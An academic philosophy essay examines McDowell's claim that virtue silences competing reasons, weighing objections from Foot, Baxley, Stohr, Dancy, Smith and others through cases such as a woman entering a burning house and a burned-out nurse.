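The danger to Elena still counts at the first of McDowell's two stages, and it is silenced at the second only if courage requires her to go in. His footnote about the stages, note 31, is meant to answer the worry that silencing would make her reckless, because if the danger gives her no reason to stay out of this house, it might not keep her out of any other. If the stairs had collapsed, or if the only thing in the bedroom were the neighbour's stamp collection, the danger would be too great or the aim too slight. It would then be rash to go in, and the danger would not be silenced.

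This answers the charge in its simple form. A reckless person would go in to save the stamps, and Elena would not, because she responds to how dangerous the fire is. It also makes some sense to say that the danger carries no further weight once she has concluded that she must go in, since she took it into account in reaching that conclusion. If she treated it on the doorstep as a new reason against going, she would be counting it twice.

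It would still be reckless for Elena to ignore the fire. A stair may give way when she is halfway up, and then she may no longer be required to go on. Until then, the danger should affect how she carries out the rescue, such as whether she keeps low and how long she spends looking for the neighbour's medicine. This is consistent with note 31, but it means that the danger is silent only in a very restricted sense. It can't count against her being on the stairs, even though she attends to it and it shapes nearly everything she does there.

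A defender of outweighing will say that the first stage already involves weighing. McDowell speaks of the gravity of the risk in comparison to the importance of the end, and if the danger mattered less in that comparison, it was outweighed. He could answer that the comparison is a matter of judgement and involves no common scale, but someone can believe that one reason outweighs another without believing in a common scale. The point about double counting does not help him much either. A council that has awarded a contract does not need to consider the losing bids again, but they were real bids. Similarly, the danger could have been a reason for Elena to stay out while she was deciding, even if it gives her no further reason once she has decided.

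In note 31, McDowell explains why the virtuous person is not reckless by letting the danger count at the outset, which brings his view closer to the model he rejects.

### No temptation, or no reason

The philosopher Jeffrey Seidman argues that McDowell explains silencing in two different ways. Motivational silencing means that Elena isn't tempted to stay out. Rational silencing means that she doesn't believe the danger gives her any reason to stay out. Seidman accepts motivational silencing, but thinks rational silencing occurs only in a small class of cases. He traces McDowell's mistake to Aristotle's statement that a life of virtue is self-sufficient, roughly that it lacks nothing. Seidman offers a different reading of that statement, which doesn't imply rational silencing.

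Either claim can be true without the other. Schuster's diner shows how someone might recognise a reason and not be tempted. Kant's good person is the opposite case, since she takes her inclinations to have no authority against duty but still has to fight them. Bakhurst notes that Kant, too, used the metaphor of silence, describing duty as a law before which all inclinations are dumb, "even though they secretly work against it". On some interpretations, Kant and McDowell disagree about whether the good person has to fight her inclinations, though Bakhurst thinks the gap is smaller than it looks.

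Rational silencing is the riskier claim because the virtuous person, by definition, gets things right. So if Elena is virtuous and believes that the danger gives her no reason to stay out, it gives her none. McDowell is therefore committed to a view about the reasons themselves as well as her psychology, and a critic can challenge it by finding a real reason that she would be wrong to dismiss.

Silencing does fit some cases. Schuster describes Connor, who is bored with domestic life and fantasises about having an affair while his partner is away. He isn't sexually dissatisfied, but the excitement of infidelity itself appeals to him. Plausibly, this excitement gives Connor no reason at all to be unfaithful, just as the pleasure of humiliating someone gives a bully no reason to do it. In both cases the attraction depends on the act being wrong. Elena's life, by contrast, was worth preserving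 before the fire started, and her neighbour's plight doesn't make it less so.

### What virtue costs

McDowell holds that a harm is by definition something one has reason to avoid. If courage leaves Elena no reason to avoid the flames, then they can't harm her in this sense, and he concludes that no sacrifice virtue demands is a genuine loss. Haug notes that McDowell credits the courageous person with a kind of serenity based on this belief, while admitting that it looks paradoxical given that she values life and health as people normally do.

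Seidman replies with the example, quoted by Vigani, of a shopkeeper who has struggled to save the business that supports his family and now has only dishonest ways left to save it. If losing the shop would be no genuine loss, his struggle makes no sense. It would be just as strange if the loss stopped mattering once the honest options ran out. Seidman says that "the lesser of two losses is still a loss", even though the shopkeeper will think dishonesty the worse one.

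Anne Margaret Baxley argues in *The price of virtue* (2007) that acting virtuously can mean losing something of value, and that wise people recognise the loss. Haug recounts several of her examples. In one, a loyal son turns down an attractive job to look after an ailing parent, and is pained by what this does to his career. Baxley thinks his career still gives him a reason to accept the job, though his parent's need gives him a stronger reason to decline it. In another, a temperate woman who has decided against a third martini can still see that it would be delicious.

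Critics such as Simon Blackburn complain that only a god could be as free from temptation as McDowell's virtuous person. McDowell replies that he is describing genuine virtue and sees no need to apologise for idealising. He grants that the best we usually meet with is virtue tainted with continence. But this doesn't answer Baxley's objection that McDowell has chosen the wrong ideal, one that might suit a being without feelings or appetites. The objection is especially awkward for someone who thinks of virtue as a form of perception, because if the son's career really is a loss, a son who saw no loss would be missing something.

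Vigani tries to show that the silencing view allows for grief. Aristotle distinguished three objects of pursuit, the noble, the expedient and the pleasant. The virtuous person decides what to do by considering what is noble, but McDowell himself says that her life may be less desirable in other respects as a result. So the shopkeeper can mourn his shop and be furious with the corrupt developer who ruined him, without treating its closing as a reason to cheat. He can say, "I did everything that I could," while knowing that he could have hidden some cash sales from the tax authorities, because on his understanding of how to run a shop, that was never an option.

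Haug argues that this is inconsistent, because Vigani needs the closing of the shop both to be a real loss, to justify the shopkeeper's grief, and not to be one, to preserve the silencing. If the shopkeeper loses something of real value, he recognises value in what dishonesty would have saved, and he no longer differs from the continent shopkeeper in the way McDowell wanted. If he doesn't, his grief is understandable but mistaken.

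The contradiction is a little less sharp than Haug makes it, because something can have value without giving a person a reason to secure it by every available means. Liberti (2022) bases her defence on this distinction in *Virtue and Continence*. Her example is the Italian lawyer Ambrosoli, who uncovered the fraudulent financial empire of the banker Sindona. He had several chances to ignore the fraud and live in peace, but he carried on even after explicit threats. In 1979 an assassin acting for the mafia killed him. Liberti claims that his family never stopped mattering to him, yet gave him no reason to drop the investigation.

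She explains how this is possible by borrowing from Jonathan Dancy, a British philosopher who holds that whether a feature counts as a reason depends on the rest of the situation. A promise to help a friend move house is normally a reason to help, but not if the friend extracted it under duress. Liberti thinks Ambrosoli's care for his family likewise kept its value, but was no longer a reason to protect them when he could do so only by giving in to corruption. He could regret the circumstances that forced the choice on him without regretting the choice. She calls this the weak version of the claim that virtue involves no genuine loss. On the strong version, he would feel no regret of any kind.

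This is the best attempt to hold both that something is lost and that the reason against acting is silenced, but the comparison with promises seems to count against it. A person who breaks a promise made under duress owes nobody an apology. Ambrosoli, however, surely owed his family at least an explanation and whatever protection he could arrange. It would be odd to owe them an explanation for exposing them to danger if that danger had never counted against what he was doing, so the debt suggests that the danger did count and was outweighed.

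Liberti also states her conclusion in terms that a defender of outweighing could accept. She says the virtuous lawyer will not see any reason to be corrupted as "motivating enough" to act on, but he could still have such a reason. She establishes something closer to motivational silencing, which Baxley never denied.

### Grief, conflict and temptation

If virtuous people can grieve, can they also be torn? Stohr (2003) argues in *Moral Cacophony* that they should sometimes find it painful and difficult to act well. Stohr's central case, as Schuster describes it, is a business owner who must fire several employees she is very fond of to keep the company going through hard times. Few people would admire an owner who found this easy and pleasant.

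Stohr therefore rejects what she calls the harmony thesis, that a virtuous person's feelings always agree with her judgment about what to do. On her view, virtuous people differ from continent people in having feelings that match correct judgments of value. The owner's pain fits the value of what her employees are losing, so it doesn't make her less virtuous. A man who felt the same pain on returning a stranger's hundred dollars would be treating the money as more important than it is. Stohr's view suits a perceptual account of virtue rather well, since the owner's pain can be part of seeing the situation accurately.

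Schuster agrees that a virtuous person can be conflicted but denies that she can be tempted. He imagines Veronica, one of the few people qualified to judge an art competition that her daughter has entered. The daughter struggles with self-esteem, and her entry isn't good enough for a prize. Veronica judges fairly, without hesitation or temptation to cheat, but feels conflicted because she is hurting her child. Connie, in the same position, is tempted but resists. Consuela blocks out her concern for her daughter until the judging is over and feels no conflict. Schuster counts Connie as merely continent and finds something suspect about Consuela, although the harmony thesis implies that Consuela is the model of virtue.

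Schuster thinks Veronica wouldn't be tempted because she sees the situation for what it is. In these circumstances, sparing her daughter and cheating are the same act, and a good person isn't drawn to cheat to spare her child's feelings. But knowing everything about an act doesn't always stop someone from wanting to do it. A patient in the dentist's chair may know that leaving means keeping the toothache and still want to leave. Schuster has shown that someone can be conflicted without being tempted, which is enough to answer McDowell's worry about weighing, but he hasn't shown that virtuous people are always like this.

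Haug argues that a virtuous person can still feel drawn toward an action that virtue rules out. He takes a case from Marcia Baron in which a man arrives at the scene of an accident. His wife is hurt and in pain but in no danger of dying, and a stranger will die without immediate help. Virtue clearly requires him to help the stranger first. Anyone who thinks acting virtuously can involve a loss should agree that the man may rightly be distressed at leaving his wife to suffer. Distress in human beings strongly tends to produce a motive to remove its cause, and Haug cites several reviews of research on emotion and the brain in support. In ordinary life this tendency is part of what makes the man a good husband. He can't suspend it during an emergency, and it would be absurd to demand that he train himself out of it in advance. So he will very likely feel drawn to his wife while he treats the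 stranger, and this doesn't make him less virtuous.

Haug argues that anyone who rejects silencing must also give up a sharp distinction between virtue and continence. He rejects silencing himself and accepts this consequence. He also points out that Baxley moves back towards McDowell's view when she explains why the temperate woman isn't tempted by the martini. Baxley says that such a person knows there is ultimately no pleasure in acting against virtue. If so, it is unclear what the woman gives up by declining the drink.

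The research Haug relies on shows that emotions prepare people to act, but not that they prepare people to do the forbidden thing in particular. The husband's distress might lead him to call out to his wife, beg a bystander to sit with her and work as fast as he can. He could do all of this to relieve her suffering without being tempted to abandon the stranger. After the shopkeeper has closed his shop, there may be no action for his sadness to prompt. Haug's argument is much more convincing when the suffering is in plain sight and the person could end it at once. It would be strange to insist that a loving husband in that position falls short of virtue if he feels any pull towards his wife.

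That concession means that a virtuous person can still be tempted. Scarre welcomes this result. He compares two men who would rather stay in bed on a Sunday than keep a promise to drive their mothers to visit someone in hospital. Both get up. Jim is content to have done his duty, while Jack also wants to become someone who would do it gladly. Scarre thinks that if Jack succeeds, he will have made his continence steadier and less effortful, and that virtue is nothing more than this. He adds that the work is never finished. This view fits Jack well, but it is harder to apply to someone like Veronica, who may never have felt the temptation she is supposed to have mastered.

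### The question that doesn't come up

Even if temptation is sometimes compatible with virtue, good people are very often untempted. Vigani's explanation draws on what psychologists call subjective construal, the way a person interprets a situation as a whole. People attend to some features of a situation more than others, then categorise what they attend to using schemas, mental representations built up from past examples. A person uses a schema only if she has it, can easily call it to mind and finds that it matches what she is attending to.

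In the case of the dropped hundred-dollar bill, the virtuous person construes the situation as an occasion to help, while a vicious person construes it as a chance to get richer. They can't differ simply in which fact they notice, because the same fact can be a reason for different actions. As Vigani points out, "it was the truth" can be a reason to be honest, but also a reason for a politician to lie when a reporter turns up with photographs. Taking other people's property has no place in the virtuous person's idea of how one acquires things, so she doesn't see the bill as a chance to get richer. Continent and incontinent people are drawn to both construals. They struggle over what sort of situation they are in, and each construal brings its own reasons.

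Vigani's psychological account makes silencing look much less mysterious. Most people who see a blind man's wallet on a café table don't weigh the advantages of stealing it against the disadvantages. But her account also shows that a person's certainty is no evidence that she sees well. Vigani mentions people with a deep fear of rejection, who read ambiguous behaviour as rejection and respond with hostility. They may have as little doubt as virtuous people do. Vigani accepts that silencing isn't peculiar to virtuous people, but says they are distinctive because they experience it reliably when virtue clearly requires something, and because they get things right. That is reasonable, but it means that getting things right is what makes them good perceivers, and that silencing contributes nothing further.

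The dropped money is also an easy case, because an honest person can dismiss "occasion for self-enrichment" as a bad description of the situation. Elena can't do that with "this fire may kill me", because it is true and, according to note 31, she must use it. If a single construal is to guide her, it has to be of what she must do, and she has to hold it while fully appreciating that doing it may kill her.

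Liberti helpfully compares Ambrosoli to a doctor, who deliberates about how to heal her patients but not about whether to. He could think hard about how to avoid corruption with his family's safety in mind, because he had no need to ask whether to avoid it. The continent lawyer starts from something vaguer, such as "I must do the virtuous thing", and has to remind himself why he should do it while temptations pull at him. Liberti takes this to be a difference in how the two men think, not merely in how they feel. She may be right about many continent people. But her example of what the virtuous lawyer assumes is that a life worth living is one in which he is not corrupted, which anyone can state and believe. A continent lawyer could believe it just as firmly, treat the question of whether to avoid corruption as closed, and still be terrified.

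### What moral perception can do without

Rational silencing seems to hold where the attraction of the wrong act depends on its being wrong, as with Connor's fantasy. It fails as a general account of virtue because it requires good people to see no reason in things that plainly matter. Motivational silencing does better, at least as a description of how good people usually are when they know what they must do. It allows exceptions like the husband at the accident, and it is compatible with grief. It is also compatible with the idea that, in one sense, the danger no longer counts against acting once Elena has taken it into account, which may be what makes silencing attractive.

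McDowell would regard this as too little, because silencing is part of his definition of salience. But we can keep moral perception and define a fact as salient when a person sees it as the reason that settles what to do. Elena hears her neighbour calling and sees that this settles what to do. She doesn't infer it from a principle, and her seeing it doesn't require that anyone be able to write down a rule that would have told her so. She can see this while also seeing that she has a great deal to lose.

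Accepting this means giving up McDowell's claim that virtue is knowledge and nothing else. If Elena's perception consists in seeing which reason is decisive, Marco can apparently have the same perception. His urge to run might then be just a fact about what he wants, as it would be on Sinhababu's desire-based account. Fear could distort his view, but if he judges the fire as accurately as she does and is just as sure that he must go in, the only remaining difference is that he finds it harder to climb the stairs.

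## Whether a person can see what is required and remain unmoved

Marco and Elena would both go into the burning house, but Marco would have to fight an urge to run. If Marco can see what Elena sees and still feel drawn the other way, someone else might see it and not feel drawn towards the neighbour at all. This person would know they ought to go in, but would stay on the pavement without a struggle. McDowell thinks nobody who shared Elena's view of the fire could do that. He first argued this in reply to Philippa Foot, a British philosopher who thought that moral requirements give reasons only to people who care about the right things.

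### Morality and etiquette

Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative. A hypothetical imperative applies to someone because of something she wants, as when we tell a traveller which train to take because we think she is going home. If she is going somewhere else, we take the advice back. A categorical imperative applies to her whatever she wants, and Kant thought moral requirements were categorical.

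In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Foot agrees that we don't take back a moral "ought" when we learn that someone doesn't care. But she points out that we don't take back the "should" of etiquette either. Etiquette requires a guest to answer a third-person invitation in the third person even if he thinks the rule is nonsense, yet few people would insist that he has a reason to follow it. So a requirement can apply to someone regardless of his desires without giving him any reason to comply.

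Foot thinks nobody has shown that morality is different. An amoral man may agree that what he is doing is immoral and take no notice. She says he is guilty of villainy but not of inconsistency. He need not be irrational either, because irrational people defeat their own purposes and he may be achieving his. When people say they simply have to do what is morally required, Foot suspects they are reporting a feeling that strict teaching has left in them, much as someone can feel that they are falling without moving downwards.

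By a desire Foot means anything a person wants, including the long-term aims of someone devoted to a family or a cause, so she isn't saying that people should be good only when they are in the mood. A charitable person wants other people's good, and this gives her a reason to help them even on a morning when the thought of helping doesn't move her. Foot suggests that good people should think of themselves as volunteers who have joined together to fight for liberty and justice. The citizens of Leningrad held out against the German army through a terrible siege, although their defence depended only on their shared devotion to the city, which nothing guaranteed.

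On this account, the amoral man can know what morality requires as well as good people do, but he wants different things. To become good, the observant old cynic would have to change what he wants, but he wouldn't need to learn anything.

Bakhurst cites an objection by D. Z. Phillips that people can give up chess or resign from a club, but nobody can resign from morality. This is true, but Foot can accept it, since she says herself that conduct still offends against morality when the offender is indifferent to it. She asks for a reason for him to mind, and his being unable to resign doesn't give him one.

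### A desire we ascribe afterwards

In *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978), McDowell concedes to Foot that someone who sees no reason to be moral need not be irrational, but they disagree about what such a person lacks. In an example of Bakhurst's, Harry plans to lay off Anthony, and Sukaina objects that losing the job will harm him. She may have to explain how, since Harry may have forgotten that Anthony has dependants or may underestimate how hard it will be for him to find other work. If Harry takes all this in and still sees no reason to keep Anthony on, Foot would say that he lacks a desire, such as a concern for Anthony's welfare, while McDowell would say that he still doesn't see the harm in the way Sukaina does.

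McDowell begins with prudence, as when a woman saves part of her wages because she expects to be poor in old age if she doesn't. We say that she wants to be comfortable later on, but according to McDowell, we credit her with this desire only because we already take her thought about old age to have moved her. *An Unrealistic Account of Moral Reasons* (Cadilha 2019) quotes him as saying that ascribing such a desire is "simply consequential" on taking the person to act for the reason we cite. Thomas Nagel had made the same point about concern for one's own future. The woman's view of the facts is enough to show what made saving attractive to her, and it didn't need a separate desire in order to move her.

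McDowell then says the same about virtue. He thinks Sukaina has a special way of seeing the facts. He rejects the view that she has a neutral conception of them, which Harry could share completely, and a desire that makes helping Anthony attractive to her. He imagines telling someone, "You don't know what it means that someone is shy and sensitive." That person may understand the words but hasn't yet appreciated how another person's shyness bears on the way he should treat her. McDowell thinks that to appreciate this is already to see a reason to be gentle.

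The argument about prudence proves less than McDowell needs. We may learn that a car's brakes were faulty only because it ran into a wall, but the faulty brakes still caused the crash. Similarly, we may learn what the woman wants only from what she does, although her wanting it was one of the causes. McDowell does undermine one easy argument for the Humean theory. We would say "she wanted to" of anyone who acted for a reason, whatever had moved her, so being able to say it is no evidence that a separate desire was at work.

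Cadilha also quotes McDowell's answer to people who think that facts, by themselves, obviously don't move us. McDowell replies that this is the same doctrine applied to the world instead of the mind, so it isn't independent evidence for separating beliefs from desires. That seems fair, but at best it leaves the two sides equally well supported. Sinhababu tries to break the tie by appealing to simplicity. Any theory needs desires to explain why hungry people buy strawberries. If desires also explain why kind people call ambulances, we don't need a second kind of state that moves people without them. McDowell then has to find something in the kind person that a desire can't explain.

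### Can one state be both belief and desire?

The usual defence of the Humean theory relies on an idea called direction of fit. The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in *Intention* (1957) with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should correct the mistake by changing what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. Beliefs are like the detective's list because they are meant to match the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's because they dispose us to make the world match them.

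The philosopher Michael Smith turned the metaphor into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. Danielle Bromwich quotes his definition, in which *p* stands for any state of affairs, such as the standing woman's having a seat. A belief that *p* tends to go out of existence when the person perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to endure and disposes her to bring *p* about. If Joan believes that the woman has a seat, she will give up that belief when she sees the woman standing. If Joan wants her to have a seat, she will still want this after seeing her, and may stand up as a result.

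The argument against combining belief and desire in a single state is that a belief that *p* which was also a desire that *p* would have to tend both to disappear and to persist in response to the same perception, which no state can do. Such a combined state is called a besire, a name that Cadilha traces to a 1986 paper by J. E. J. Altham. Many readers think that McDowell's virtuous person has besires. Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, notes that Smith calls the idea "just plain incoherent".

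Margaret Little's *Virtue as knowledge* (1997) defends the thesis in its title against this argument. According to Law, Little argues that one state may have two contents, each with its own direction of fit. Joan's state could be both a belief that the woman's discomfort calls for giving her a seat and a desire to give her one. If Joan learned that the woman preferred to stand, she would lose the belief. If she noticed that she was still sitting, the desire would remain and prompt her to get up. No single perception would require the state both to vanish and to remain, so the contradiction disappears.

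Little is surely right that a besire can coherently combine a belief and a desire with different contents. Moral perception never required the two contents to be the same. People who believe that a famine calls for help may want help to arrive, but they don't also believe that it has arrived. Edwards (2011), in *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, argues that we have to distinguish several types of besire before we can assess theories that rely on them. Smith's charge of incoherence is a good example, because it applies to a besire with one content but not to Little's version.

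But a Humean can now ask why we should call Joan's belief and desire one state instead of two that occur together. Even if they always occur together, they are two states if Joan could lose her desire to help while still believing, for the same reasons and with the same understanding, that the woman's discomfort called for help. Little's argument shows that besires are logically possible, but to find out whether anyone has them, we need to look at people who seem to have one without the other.

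### Any judgment, or the full view

According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgment is moved by it, even a mediocre person whose judgment is half-hearted. McDowell makes the narrower claim that nobody can have the virtuous person's full view of a situation without being moved by it. A man who sincerely judged that cruelty was wrong and felt nothing would refute internalism but not McDowell's claim, because he might have reached the judgment without having that view.

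Cadilha takes McDowell to mean that anyone who believes she should return a dropped wallet must want to return it, and objects that we often think we must do one thing and want to do another. But even internalism allows for conflicting motives. And when McDowell says that only people "whose wills are influenced appropriately" possess the relevant conceptions, he means the kind of conceptions a virtuous person has. Someone can believe that she should return the wallet without having such a conception, for example because her mother always said so.

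The two essays also differ on how much having the full view guarantees. In 1978 McDowell says that anyone who shares the virtuous person's view must see a reason to act on it, which leaves room for someone who sees the reason and does something else. A year later, in *Virtue and Reason*, he says that a genuine exercise of the sensitivity would make action inevitable. The 1978 claim is easier to believe, but it is too weak to make virtue the same thing as knowledge.

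McDowell guarantees only that a person with the full view will be moved, which protects him from many supposed counterexamples. But, as with Ruth's clouded view, a defender has to say what else would be missing from an unmoved person's view.

### The nurse who no longer cares

The American philosopher Michael Stocker argues in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that people often see what is good and have no wish to pursue it. Tiredness, illness, despair or general apathy can have this effect. He describes a politician who in his youth cared about suffering all over the world and worked to relieve it. The politician now cares only about his family and close friends. He remembers his past and knows that he could still do a great deal for others, but he no longer wants to.

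The burned-out nurse is a similar case, and a harder one for McDowell than someone who never cared, because she once had as full a view of a frightened patient as anyone has. Smith uses cases of this kind against besires. He thinks ordinary experience shows that people can fully appreciate the considerations that used to move them and remain unmoved. If so, the nurse has lost the desire and kept the belief, which she couldn't have done if they were one state.

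Smith nevertheless accepts a form of internalism. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he holds that someone who judges an action right will be motivated to do it unless she is practically irrational, and he treats depression as one possible source of such irrationality. But Bromwich observes that once we add a qualification like "other things being equal", it is no longer clear that the motivation is internal to the belief, since it also depends on something outside the belief. Smith can accept this because he thinks beliefs and desires are distinct, but a believer in besires can't, because a state that is partly a desire can't be present while the desire is absent.

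McDowell would reply that the nurse's view has changed. She still knows that her patient is frightened, but the fear no longer strikes her as a reason to go in and explain things slowly. This is somewhat plausible, since depressed people often say that everything looks flat or pointless. *Merleau-Ponty, Moral Perception, and Metaethical Internalism* objects that this reply threatens to make the thesis true by definition. Its more interesting objection is that people in this condition can notice the gap between what a situation calls for and what they feel. If the nurse couldn't see what the patient's fear called for, she would have no gap to notice and no reason to reproach herself for sitting at her desk.

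McDowell could answer that she only remembers what fear calls for, as someone may remember that a joke was funny without finding it funny now. We can test this by giving her patients unlike any she has nursed before. If she is relying on memory, she should do badly with them, for example by missing a fear that shows itself as rudeness or recommending reassurance for a patient who would find it patronising. If she does as well as she did in her best years, and can explain her answers, then we can detect no change in her view except by looking at whether she gets up.

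A poor result would be harder to interpret. Depression can slow people down at almost everything, so we would also need to test her on an equally subtle task unrelated to anyone's welfare, such as judging whether a singer is slightly flat. Even if she had become worse only at reading patients, a Humean could explain this using Sinhababu's claim that desires direct attention, since a nurse who no longer wants to help will look less carefully. The test could therefore provide strong evidence against McDowell's guarantee, but only much weaker evidence for it.

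### Two ways of seeing the same room

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty offers a way to treat motivation as part of perception while allowing that motivation can fail. When someone stands too close to us in conversation, we feel a need to step back without first noting the distance and treating it as a reason. *Merleau-Ponty, Moral Perception, and Metaethical Internalism* applies this to a teacher who sees anxious students looking for badly numbered classrooms on the first day of term. If their anxiety is in the foreground, she is already inclined to help them. If her own lateness is in the foreground, she may notice the same anxiety and hurry past. Our view of a cube drawing can switch in a similar way, between seeing the cube from above and seeing it from the side.

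The paper uses this to explain Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. The volunteers still thought it was wrong to hurt people, and many were visibly distressed. But the experimenter's authority had moved into the foreground and the victim's pain into the background.

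This gives McDowell a much-needed difference in perception that we could look for separately, for example by asking the volunteers afterwards what they remember hearing or by tracking what they looked at. But McDowell also has to concede a good deal, because on this account a volunteer whose attention is on the experimenter still perceives that the shocks are wrong. The account helps least with the nurse, because nothing else in the ward has claimed her attention, and she may be looking straight at the patient's fear without being moved by it.

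### Dancy: a state that can move us but need not

Jonathan Dancy, whose view of reasons Liberti borrowed to defend silencing, proposed another way out in *Moral Reasons* (1993). He distinguishes states that can't exist without motivating, such as besires, from states that can motivate in their own right but sometimes fail to motivate at all. Dancy thinks beliefs are of the second kind. When Joan sees that the woman is uncomfortable, this moves her without any help from a separate desire. When the nurse sees that her patient is frightened, she may be in the same sort of state that used to get her out of her chair, but it no longer moves her. Dancy holds that wanting to help is simply being motivated to help, so desire isn't one of the things that produce motivation.

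The proposal fits Dancy's general view that what a consideration does depends on its context. When a promise is a reason to help a friend move house, he sees no need to count the absence of duress as part of that reason. Similarly, he can say that the nurse's perception would move her if she were well, without counting her good health as part of what would move her.

A Humean will ask why the missing condition isn't just a desire. Dancy has a good answer in the nurse's case. If she has lost interest in everything, including food and music, she may need sleep or treatment, and neither is a desire directed at her patients. Stocker's politician is a harder case for Dancy. He has plenty of energy and still does a great deal for his children. He has lost his motivation to help distant strangers in particular, and this is most naturally described as a loss of concern for them.

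McDowell holds both that seeing what matters can move a person without help from a separate desire and that nobody can see it fully without being moved. Dancy accepts the first claim but rejects the second. If he is right, Humeans are wrong about motivation, but someone entirely without concern might still share the virtuous person's view of what to do.

### The man who judges and does not care

Foot's amoral man differs from the nurse and the politician because he may never have cared. Internalists often reply that he isn't making moral judgments, because when he calls a lie wrong, he means only that other people call it wrong. R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher, described this as using "wrong" in inverted commas.

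We can test this reply without asking whether the amoral man feels anything. Someone who only reports other people's opinions can't tell when everyone around him is mistaken. Suppose all the man's colleagues think it fair to pay their firm's cleaners late. He says it isn't, because the cleaners have the least savings to fall back on, but he is untroubled by it. He didn't get this judgment from his colleagues. If he regularly makes such judgments and defends them well, it is hard to see why we should say he uses moral words only in inverted commas, except to protect the theory.

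Smith prefers a comparison with colour. In his example, a woman blind from birth is connected to a machine that lets her feel through her skin which colour an object has. She applies colour words as reliably as anyone. Some philosophers would say that she has mastered these words, and others would say that she hasn't, because she has never had the experiences that normally go with them. Smith argues that her reliability can't settle the matter, because both sides already accept it. He thinks the amoralist's reliable use of moral words likewise can't settle whether the amoralist has mastered them.

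The comparison between the amoralist and the blind woman is a good one, but it may leave little of the internalist's original claim. The blind woman can sort a basket of fruit by colour and warn us about a red light. If the amoralist is like her, he can pick out what is wrong in new cases, and the dispute is about whether to call this a moral judgment.

McDowell doesn't need to join that dispute, because his guarantee doesn't cover every judgment. He can accept that the amoral man judges correctly, as Harry may when he judges that it would be wrong to lay off Anthony, and say that both lack the virtuous person's special way of seeing. Cadilha objects that if they need a conversion to acquire it, seeing moral reasons becomes a matter of luck, open only to people with a decent upbringing. But learning to read music also depends on luck, and this doesn't cast doubt on what musicians know. Her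 more serious worry, which disagreement among thoughtful people already raised, is that we can't tell a conversion to better sight from a conversion to a new prejudice.

Cadilha cites the German philosopher Axel Honneth, who says that we can't argue someone who is closed to modern music into enjoying twelve-tone music. This suggests a fairer test of what the amoral man lacks. A critic who takes no pleasure in such music may still hear how a piece is put together. If he couldn't tell an inspired performance from a merely accurate one, that would be evidence that he also fails to hear something. If he could, his hearing would not seem to explain his lack of pleasure. We can likewise ask whether the amoral man can tell a sincere apology from a merely correct one, or a cruel joke from an affectionate one in the same words. This is partly an empirical question, and philosophers often turn to psychopathy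 and brain injury to answer it.

### The man who goes in anyway

Marco makes the right judgment, it moves him, and he acts on it. He is therefore neither listless nor amoral, and he presents no difficulty for internalism. He is awkward for McDowell because he seems to have all the knowledge he needs to act well, yet he isn't virtuous.

McDowell answers that Marco's urge to run clouds his view, so that it only partly matches Elena's. Cadilha finds it odd that, on this account, people of different character would have minds with different structures. The virtuous person would have a besire, while everyone else would have a belief and a desire in the ordinary Humean way.

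Practice sometimes changes how people get from thought to action. A learner driver sees a brake light, thinks that she should slow down and then brakes, while an experienced driver brakes without that intermediate thought. But we wouldn't infer that the learner had failed to see what the light required. If Marco became braver over the years and came to act on his judgment without effort, that might be the same sort of improvement.

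Liberti considers and rejects a deflationary view, on which virtuous people are merely more reliable than continent people at choosing virtue over other things they value. The view is ambiguous about how Marco is less reliable. He could sometimes misjudge what to do, or he could always judge correctly but occasionally fail to act on his judgment. Only the first would show that he knows less than Elena. A man who always recognises what a situation requires has the reliable sensitivity that McDowell identifies with virtue, even if he sometimes fails to do it.

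To find out whether fear clouds Marco's view, we could compare how he judges someone else's decision with how he judges his own. Suppose he hears about a fire in another town, where someone else has to decide whether to go in, and he explains what that person should do and why. Later he faces the same decision on his own street. If fear clouds his view, his account should get worse in ways that go beyond hesitation. He might think the fire engine was closer than it was, fail to notice that the stairs were sound, or begin to wonder whether the neighbour had already got out by the back door. Mistakes that all favoured staying outside would be evidence of clouding, and we could find them whether or not he went in.

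Some continent people would probably make such mistakes. But fear can also make people more observant, and Marco might smell gas before Elena did. Even if he does make a mistake, it might not be the kind McDowell needs. If Marco thinks the stairs are somewhat weaker than they are and climbs them anyway because his neighbour is calling, he has misjudged the stairs but still sees why he should climb them.

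## How caring might shape perception: attention, content and emotion

If fear can make Marco misjudge the stairs, caring about his neighbour might make him judge other things better. He might be quicker to hear the shouting, or to remember that someone who can't walk unaided will still be in the bedroom. In *Seeing and Caring* (1995), Margaret Little argues that caring about people and about moral ends makes someone reliably aware of the details that matter morally. She calls this role of caring "pivotal though contingent", and distinguishes it from a stronger claim about what it takes to understand moral concepts.

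Because the role is contingent, Little can allow that someone who cared about nobody might notice everything Joan notices on the train, but only if some other interest kept that person's attention on how strangers are faring. Caring is pivotal if other interests seldom do this for long. The pickpocket spots the woman's full hands, but he stops looking once he decides she has nothing worth taking, so he won't notice if she turns pale. Joan doesn't have to know in advance what to look for, because anything that affects the woman's welfare affects something Joan cares about.

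### Kindness and hunger

Sinhababu also thinks that caring makes people notice more, but he takes caring to be a desire that works much as hunger does. Both direct attention, make people impatient with delays, and have stronger effects when their object is more vivid. Strawberries tempt a hungry shopper more when she can see how red they are than when packaging hides them. Hearing an injured man moan moves a kind person more than seeing him through a soundproof window. Vividness makes little difference to people without the desire. Someone who has just eaten may ignore the strawberries or wonder how they evolved, and a callous passer-by may ignore the man or think about robbing him. Similarly, an honest person notices that a convenient remark would be a lie, while a thoroughly dishonest one may not care enough to notice.

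In reply to the objection that a meal ends hunger but nothing similar ends kindness, Sinhababu says that many desires can't be ended in this way. Chess players who have just won, for example, don't say that they will be content to lose for the next four hours. He adds in a note that professional carers can suffer from empathy fatigue, which suggests that kindness may become depleted, and he counts this in favour of the comparison with hunger. Empathy fatigue fits less well with Little's view. If a nurse's concern runs out towards the end of a long shift, her awareness of her patients will be unreliable when she most needs something to rely on.

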